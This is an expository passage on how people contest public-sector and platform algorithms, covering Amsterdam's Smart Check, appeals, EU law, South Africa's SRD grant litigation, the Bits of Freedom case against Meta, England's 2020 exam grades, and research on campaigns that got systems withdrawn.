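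Berkers's comparison is the right one for a city that has already decided how much to investigate and only has to choose who does the screening, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who wants less investigation. National law obliges Amsterdam to enforce the rules but leaves it some freedom. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) redefined a breach of the duty to report information as a deliberate breach aimed at misusing benefits. The city also planned lower fines and shorter repayment periods for unintentional debts. These changes came from a wider policy on poverty, so they can't be credited to the dispute over Smart Check, but they address the distrust that claimants had complained about.

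Caseworkers' bias remained. Groot Wassink conceded in a 2024 draft letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city could not prevent bias, because everyone has some. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. This is a sensible way to measure the problem, because if staff investigate only people they suspect, the city never finds out how often everyone else makes mistakes. Smart Check's training data had the same gap. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

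### Consultation without the power to refuse

The city's account concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing Smart Check. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the project to other civil servants as an example of how to involve citizens. The city's conclusion is accurate about the removed variables, which the designers might have kept without the Participation Council. The city's account also notes that the city council's eventual concerns reflected those of the claimants.

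The claimants' letter rejected the software, but the city treated it as useful feedback on how to improve the design. There is also little sign that the letter caused the project to end. The team continued for 20 months after receiving it, and Groot Wassink stopped the project because of the pilot's results. If the bias tests had gone well, the city would probably have kept using the software against the advice of the people it scored.

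The city was entitled to overrule the Participation Council, which was an advisory body, and other residents also have an interest in how the city checks applications. The guidelines warn that a decision will sometimes go against what citizens want, and tell staff to be clear from the start about what participants can influence. But although the Amsterdam project could be stopped for bias, it had no procedure for objections to the project itself. The designers could remove a variable but could not decide whether finding the 3 per cent justified profiling every applicant, and nobody passed that question to people who could decide it.

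A modest remedy would have been to send the letter to the city council in the spring of 2022, with the executive's reasons for disagreeing, and to pause until the council had voted. Elected politicians could then have debated the principle before the city had spent most of the money and before any applicant was investigated because of a score, though claimants would still have had no veto. IJmker later complained that the city's many protocols had obscured questions such as what kinds of profiling are justified, which she considered political and impossible to put "into a checkbox".

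The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, before the April vote. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained in the published decision that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision did not mention Smart Check. Until the city had prepared a replacement, it would consult on important decisions with organisations that represent claimants, but no regulation would set out how.

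## Appeals, courts and collective pressure after deployment

Amsterdam's benefit claimants could object to Smart Check before it scored anyone, but most people first come across a decision system after it has refused them something. They can then appeal, go to court, or join others in pressuring whoever runs it.

### What an appeal needs

Suppose a housing office's software rejects a tenant because its records show a debt that she repaid last year. To appeal, she has to know about the decision and the deadline for responding. She also needs specific reasons, since a letter that mentions only "insufficient priority" would not prompt her to send a receipt. Someone with the power to reverse the decision then has to read what she sends, because running the same records through the same software would only reject her again.

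Another applicant may really owe money but think that old debts should not count against people who need a home. The software has made no mistake in his case, so an appeal that looks for mistakes can't help him. Unlike the tenant, who is contesting one result, he is contesting the rule, and he has to persuade someone who can change it for everybody. Organisations more often let people challenge individual results. This costs them less, and it may even protect a bad rule by satisfying the most persistent complainants one at a time.

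*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier research to propose that AI systems stay open to human intervention throughout their life cycle. Its framework has five features: built-in safeguards, controls over automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also has six working practices, including testing after launch, third-party oversight, and an "agonistic" approach to development that treats conflict between groups as normal and makes room for it. Explanations and human review would help the tenant with the repaid debt. Outside scrutiny and agonistic development would do more for the man who objects to the rule, but the framework can't oblige the housing office to change the rule after hearing him.

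People may be unable to use even a well-designed appeals procedure. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people seeking land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. These people faced serious barriers to using their legal rights and relied on lawyers and charity staff. Someone who loses a day's pay for each visit to an office, or who will need the same official's goodwill next month, has good reason to give up. Karusala and colleagues borrow from global health the idea of accompaniment, which means supporting a person for as long as they need it, and argue that public services should take on more of this burden. On this view, an agency that waits for appeals will receive the fewest from the people it has harmed most. Such barriers might also help explain why British respondents in the welfare surveys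 were hardly more willing to accept AI when told that claimants could appeal.

### Working out a visa system from outside

Canada's immigration department publishes more about its software than most agencies do, but applicants still struggle to understand their results. Its system sorts temporary visa applications by risk level, which affects how and in what order staff handle them. Before launching such software, a Canadian agency must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the system affects access to services, uses sensitive data, or leaves people a way to seek redress. The total score places the system in one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The department published its assessment and a review by the National Research Council.

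*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents stress transparency, procedural safeguards and limited impact. Applicants could not see how their cases had been judged, so they compared outcomes with one another and formed informal theories about the system's criteria. The assessment describes one procedure for all, but applicants' experience of it depended on their position in the world, including their nationality. Waiting also harmed applicants in ways the assessment did not adequately capture.

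Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a separate spreadsheet-based program that condenses long files into short summaries for officers. Immigration lawyers have complained of standard refusals that seem unconnected to the evidence. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. An applicant who receives such a refusal can't easily tell whether the risk level, the summary or the officer's judgement was responsible, which makes it even harder to know what to contest.

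The forum can't settle this, because its members see only their own files and the most confident theory may be wrong. People who post about their visas are probably also more worried and better connected than those who don't. But people have to discover a rule before they can contest it, and pooling a hundred similar refusals may reveal one that would look like bad luck in a single appeal.

### What European law lets people demand

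European Union law gives people some of what Canadian applicants lacked. Three laws matter most here.

| Law | What a person can demand | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision; in many cases, human review and a chance to contest it | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, though the EU has postponed related duties |
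| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Reasons when a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking rules, and a way to complain; the main ranking criteria; on very large platforms, a feed without profiling | 17 February 2024 (August 2023 for the first very large platforms) |

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or on agreement, the person can give their own view, contest the result and insist that a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

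In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to escape these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In a later case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company could meet this duty by telling her how different data would have changed the result. This would help the tenant with the repaid debt much more than a description of the model.

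The AI Act's right to an explanation also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of software, if the system is in a listed field such as benefits, employment, schooling or migration and the decision seriously affects someone. It doesn't include a right to have the decision reversed. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most duties on high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027. The postponed duties include telling people that an organisation is using such a system on them, and people who don't know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation. The postponement also affects the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an organisation might argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

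Under the DSA, a platform that hides a post for breaking its rules must tell the author why, and must not use software alone to decide the author's complaint. The author can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. The author has no right to reasons when a post ranks low only because the formula predicts few reactions. The author can read the main ranking criteria in the platform's terms but can't demand different weights. None of the three laws gives an individual a general right to change a rule that a system applies correctly and lawfully. To get the rule changed, people usually have to argue in court that the rule itself is unlawful.

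### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults under 60 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks each application against tax, student-aid, unemployment-insurance and population records, and uses bank data to check how much money the applicant received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 fails the means test.

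Suppose R700 arrives in the account of a woman with no job. If she was collecting it for a neighbour without a bank account, a letter from him might win her appeal, but the regulations barred people from submitting evidence on appeal that they had not supplied with their application. If the money was a gift from her brother for a funeral, even a full hearing would not help unless the government changed its definition of income, which includes gifts.

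The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to the High Court in 2023 to change the rules. The judgment by Twala (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. The applicants said that online-only applications shut out people without smartphones, that the databases were out of date, and that a bank balance can't show why money arrived. The government replied that the checks prevented fraud, that no other test of income was as reliable, and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or their chief. The National Treasury warned that ignoring gifts and loans could cost up to R60 billion a year, when the grant's entire budget was R33.6 billion.

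The government conceded that its appeals were too narrow, and said that a wider process would deal with anyone wrongly excluded. This was a real concession to the woman with the neighbour's money, but it was also the one that required the least change, because it would correct mistakes one at a time and leave the definition of income and the online form as they were.

Individual appeals could not have been enough, because people who did not apply had no refusal to appeal against. New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only, and approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the drop in recipients to the updated digital process. But applications fell by almost the same proportion, from 15.8 million to 8.1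 million, so the share approved stayed at 69 per cent. The immediate drop therefore came from people who did not apply, rather than from stricter vetting of those who did. Some may have lacked a phone, and others may have realised that they no longer qualified, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

The vetting probably made many mistakes too. University researchers and Treasury staff estimated in a 2021 report that the checks could wrongly reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. They based this on the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs, not on a count of actual errors. At a later hearing, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the applicants cited a database error rate of 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals failed. That failure rate is very weak evidence of how many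 refusals were right. Appeals could fail that often because nearly all the refusals were right, or because the appeal repeats the same checks and allows no new evidence.

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the applicants, finding the online-only rule, the bank and database checks and the appeal process unlawful. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively and raise the income limit with the cost of living. *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, reports that the court also ordered the government to let people present new evidence on appeal. Gaffley notes that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves. The software here was simple and mainly compared deposits with a limit. The court objected to what officials had set it to count and to how much they relied on the result.

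The ruling has so far changed little for applicants. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reports that the High Court let the government appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) describes the government's warning that a wider grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November. About 8 million people still receive R370. The case has also delayed a permanent income-support policy, because the Treasury insisted that the social development department wait for the judgment.

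An earlier lawsuit got a smaller result much faster. In June 2022 the civil society organisation Black Sash challenged the R350 income limit, and the government settled. By August the limit was R624, the official food poverty line at the time. The settlement did not provide for future increases, and the limit is still R624 although the food poverty line has risen to R855. The settlement also left the definition of income and the online-only rule in place, so the second lawsuit had to challenge both.

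The Treasury's objection about cost is stronger against some of the court's orders than others. A government can let people submit a neighbour's letter without rewriting its budget, but raising the grant for millions of people means taking money from something else, which is normally a decision for elected politicians. South Africa's constitution gives judges some authority over that decision because it requires the state to widen access to social assistance over time, though only "within its available resources". A country without such a clause might have to leave the amount of a grant entirely to politicians.

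### A feed choice that lasts

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed of posts in time order, as the DSA requires, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps returned those who chose it to the personalised feed the next time they logged on. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued the company in Amsterdam (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*).

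On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when the user moved around the app or closed it, and to make the option easy to reach. The DSA requires direct and easy access to such settings and forbids designs that manipulate users. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that having to choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue and infringes users' autonomy. The court treated autonomy as part of the freedom to gather information, which was especially important because a Dutch election was due on 29 October.

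The change came too late for the election. Meta argued that it would need six to twelve months, and an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. Meta also argued that the matter belonged to regulators rather than national courts. The Irish regulator and the European Commission are the main authorities that could have acted for users across the EU. Fabbri considers Meta's argument legally unsound, but it has some practical force, since a separate ruling in each country could produce 27 versions of Instagram.

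On appeal, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, but reserved its objections for full proceedings later. It still argued that the case was not urgent. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days. Facebook earned more than that daily amount in a minute in 2020, so the penalty probably wasn't the company's only reason to comply.

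The group also lost some points. It argued that a small downward arrow on Instagram did not show users clearly enough that they had a choice, but the judges thought people would recognise it as a common menu symbol. The court did not consider the group's complaint that the unprofiled feed lacked useful functions, because the group had not tied it to a specific demand. A platform can therefore obey the orders and still make the unprofiled feed less attractive.

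*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how Bits of Freedom spent months repeatedly testing whether Meta was obeying the court, with help from users and technical experts. Meta often shows different groups of users different designs to see which works best, so the testers could not always tell whether they had found an experiment, a fault or a breach of the order. By August 2026 Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders. It has asked the Dutch Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. That court will examine how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts.

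The orders cover only users in the Netherlands and leave Meta's ranking formula unchanged. Letting people avoid the formula does little for a creator who depends on it or a teacher whose outburst has gone viral. It may be that few people use the option, and in the experiment on X, switching long-standing users to a chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. Still, Bits of Freedom won a lasting change for every user in the Netherlands within months, while the South African applicants are still waiting. Bits of Freedom was asking Meta to honour a choice that the law already required, and the change needed no public money.

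### England's exam grades

People sometimes get a rule changed without a court ruling. When Covid-19 closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its A-level exams, which decide most university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, thought teachers' estimates were too generous, so it used a model that fitted each school's ranking to a spread of grades based largely on the school's past results. It kept the teachers' grades for very small classes, and this exception tended to favour private schools.

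The results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. A gifted pupil at a school with no recent top grades could be denied one because of the results of pupils who had left years before. She could not appeal herself. Her school could, but only on narrow grounds such as wrong data, and a grade correctly calculated from the school's past results involved no data error. Pupils protested in the streets, lawyers prepared challenges, and on 17 August the government let all pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

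The pupils had several advantages that benefit applicants seldom have. They all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Their families came from every part of society, including the parts that ministers listen to. The government also had another set of grades ready to use. The reversal caused problems too, because the share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, and universities had to find room for many more qualified applicants. Because of the protest, teachers' knowledge of their pupils took priority over consistency between years, which Ofqual had put first.

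### Users who act together inside a feed

Users can influence a recommender system without persuading officials, because the software learns from what they do. Some deliberately like, watch or comment on posts by creators they believe a platform is suppressing, so that the software will recommend those posts to others. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of such platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Their paper, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, also uses a mathematical model to work out when such efforts can succeed.

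The model represents collaborative filtering, a common method that predicts a person's tastes from those of similar people. The software arranges everyone's ratings in a grid and keeps only the strongest patterns, because it can't capture every detail. A small group with unusual tastes may form a pattern too weak to keep, so its members get recommendations that suit the majority.

A small example shows how coordination helps. Four readers each give a popular book 5 points, and two others give a niche book 5. The strength of each group's rating pattern is the rating times the square root of the number of readers, which is 10 for the popular book and about 7.1 for the niche one. If the software drops any pattern weaker than 7.5, it loses the information about what the two niche readers like and offers them the popular book. If one of the four popular-book readers also gives the niche book 4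 points, the weaker pattern rises just above 7.5 and the software keeps it. Everyone, including the reader who helped, then gets the book they prefer.

Rating the niche book too highly spoils the result. If all four majority readers give it 4 points, the two tastes become almost indistinguishable, the weaker pattern falls to about 5.2, and the software recommends the niche book to everyone. Fedorova and colleagues prove that coordination improves recommendations when the extra ratings are high enough for the software to detect the minority's taste but not so high that it treats the helpers as members of the minority. They also provide a method for finding such a rating, but it requires the participants to share information.

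Platforms may gain from this kind of protest. If a company measures success by total engagement, the single helper in the example raises that total from 30 points to 34. A company that cares only about recommending what people like best also gains. Unlike a boycott, this tactic increases activity on the platform, so the company has little reason to correct the fault that provoked the protest. Users do unpaid work to repair its recommendations, and may have to keep doing it.

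The researchers also simulated a campaign with real data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after adding invented activity in support of ten little-known books and their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for readers with niche tastes, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign included 80 per cent of the users who mainly read the most popular books, and a real movement is unlikely to recruit so many. Ratings also don't show why people gave them, and a group can coordinate just as well to make a writer's books less visible as to promote them.

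### Why organisations withdraw systems

Some people want a system removed rather than better recommendations or a fairer appeal. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against systems in policing, benefits, hiring, housing, education, social media and other fields. By the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems because of actual or possible harm, and the other 16 were still in use.

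The team began with cases it knew from research, then searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and looked for more examples outside the United States and Europe. It chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public records, and stopped when further cases added no new themes. For each case, it built a timeline from sources such as news reports, court papers and social media posts.

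"The Fall of an Algorithm" identifies six recurring phases in campaigns against harmful algorithms. Someone discovers a harm, and critics gather evidence about its cause and publicise what they find. The critics then confront the organisation, which decides what to do and may finally shut the system down. Campaigns often repeated a phase, especially when the organisation ignored or tried to discredit its critics. In Arkansas, software cut the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the software off and go back to human assessors. No state official could explain why the software had cut that person's hours. The state gave up the software three years later, after lawyers and journalists had taken up the case and a court had ruled against the state.

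Other organisations gave in within days or hours. Johnson and colleagues link whether and how quickly organisations gave in to how many people knew about a system and could examine it, how visible the criticism was, how the organisation had built and marketed the system, and what regulation applied. England's exam grades fit this pattern well. Jordan's Takaful programme, which uses an algorithm to allocate cash to poor families, was still running despite criticism when the researchers wrote. Most of the abandoned systems were already in use, so they had often harmed people before anyone stopped them.

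The 24 withdrawals out of 40 cases cannot be read as a success rate, because the study included a case only if somebody had called for the system's end or its owner had dropped it over harm, and only if the case was well documented publicly. The study would miss a system that refuses people who never learn it exists, or one that an agency stopped using because the contract was too expensive. The researchers also suspect that some organisations had undisclosed motives, such as pressure from shareholders.

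A timeline can also make a campaign look more effective than it was, because an objection may come before a withdrawal without causing it, as with Smart Check. Withdrawals also do not always last, and Los Angeles County gave up one child-welfare model but later adopted another.
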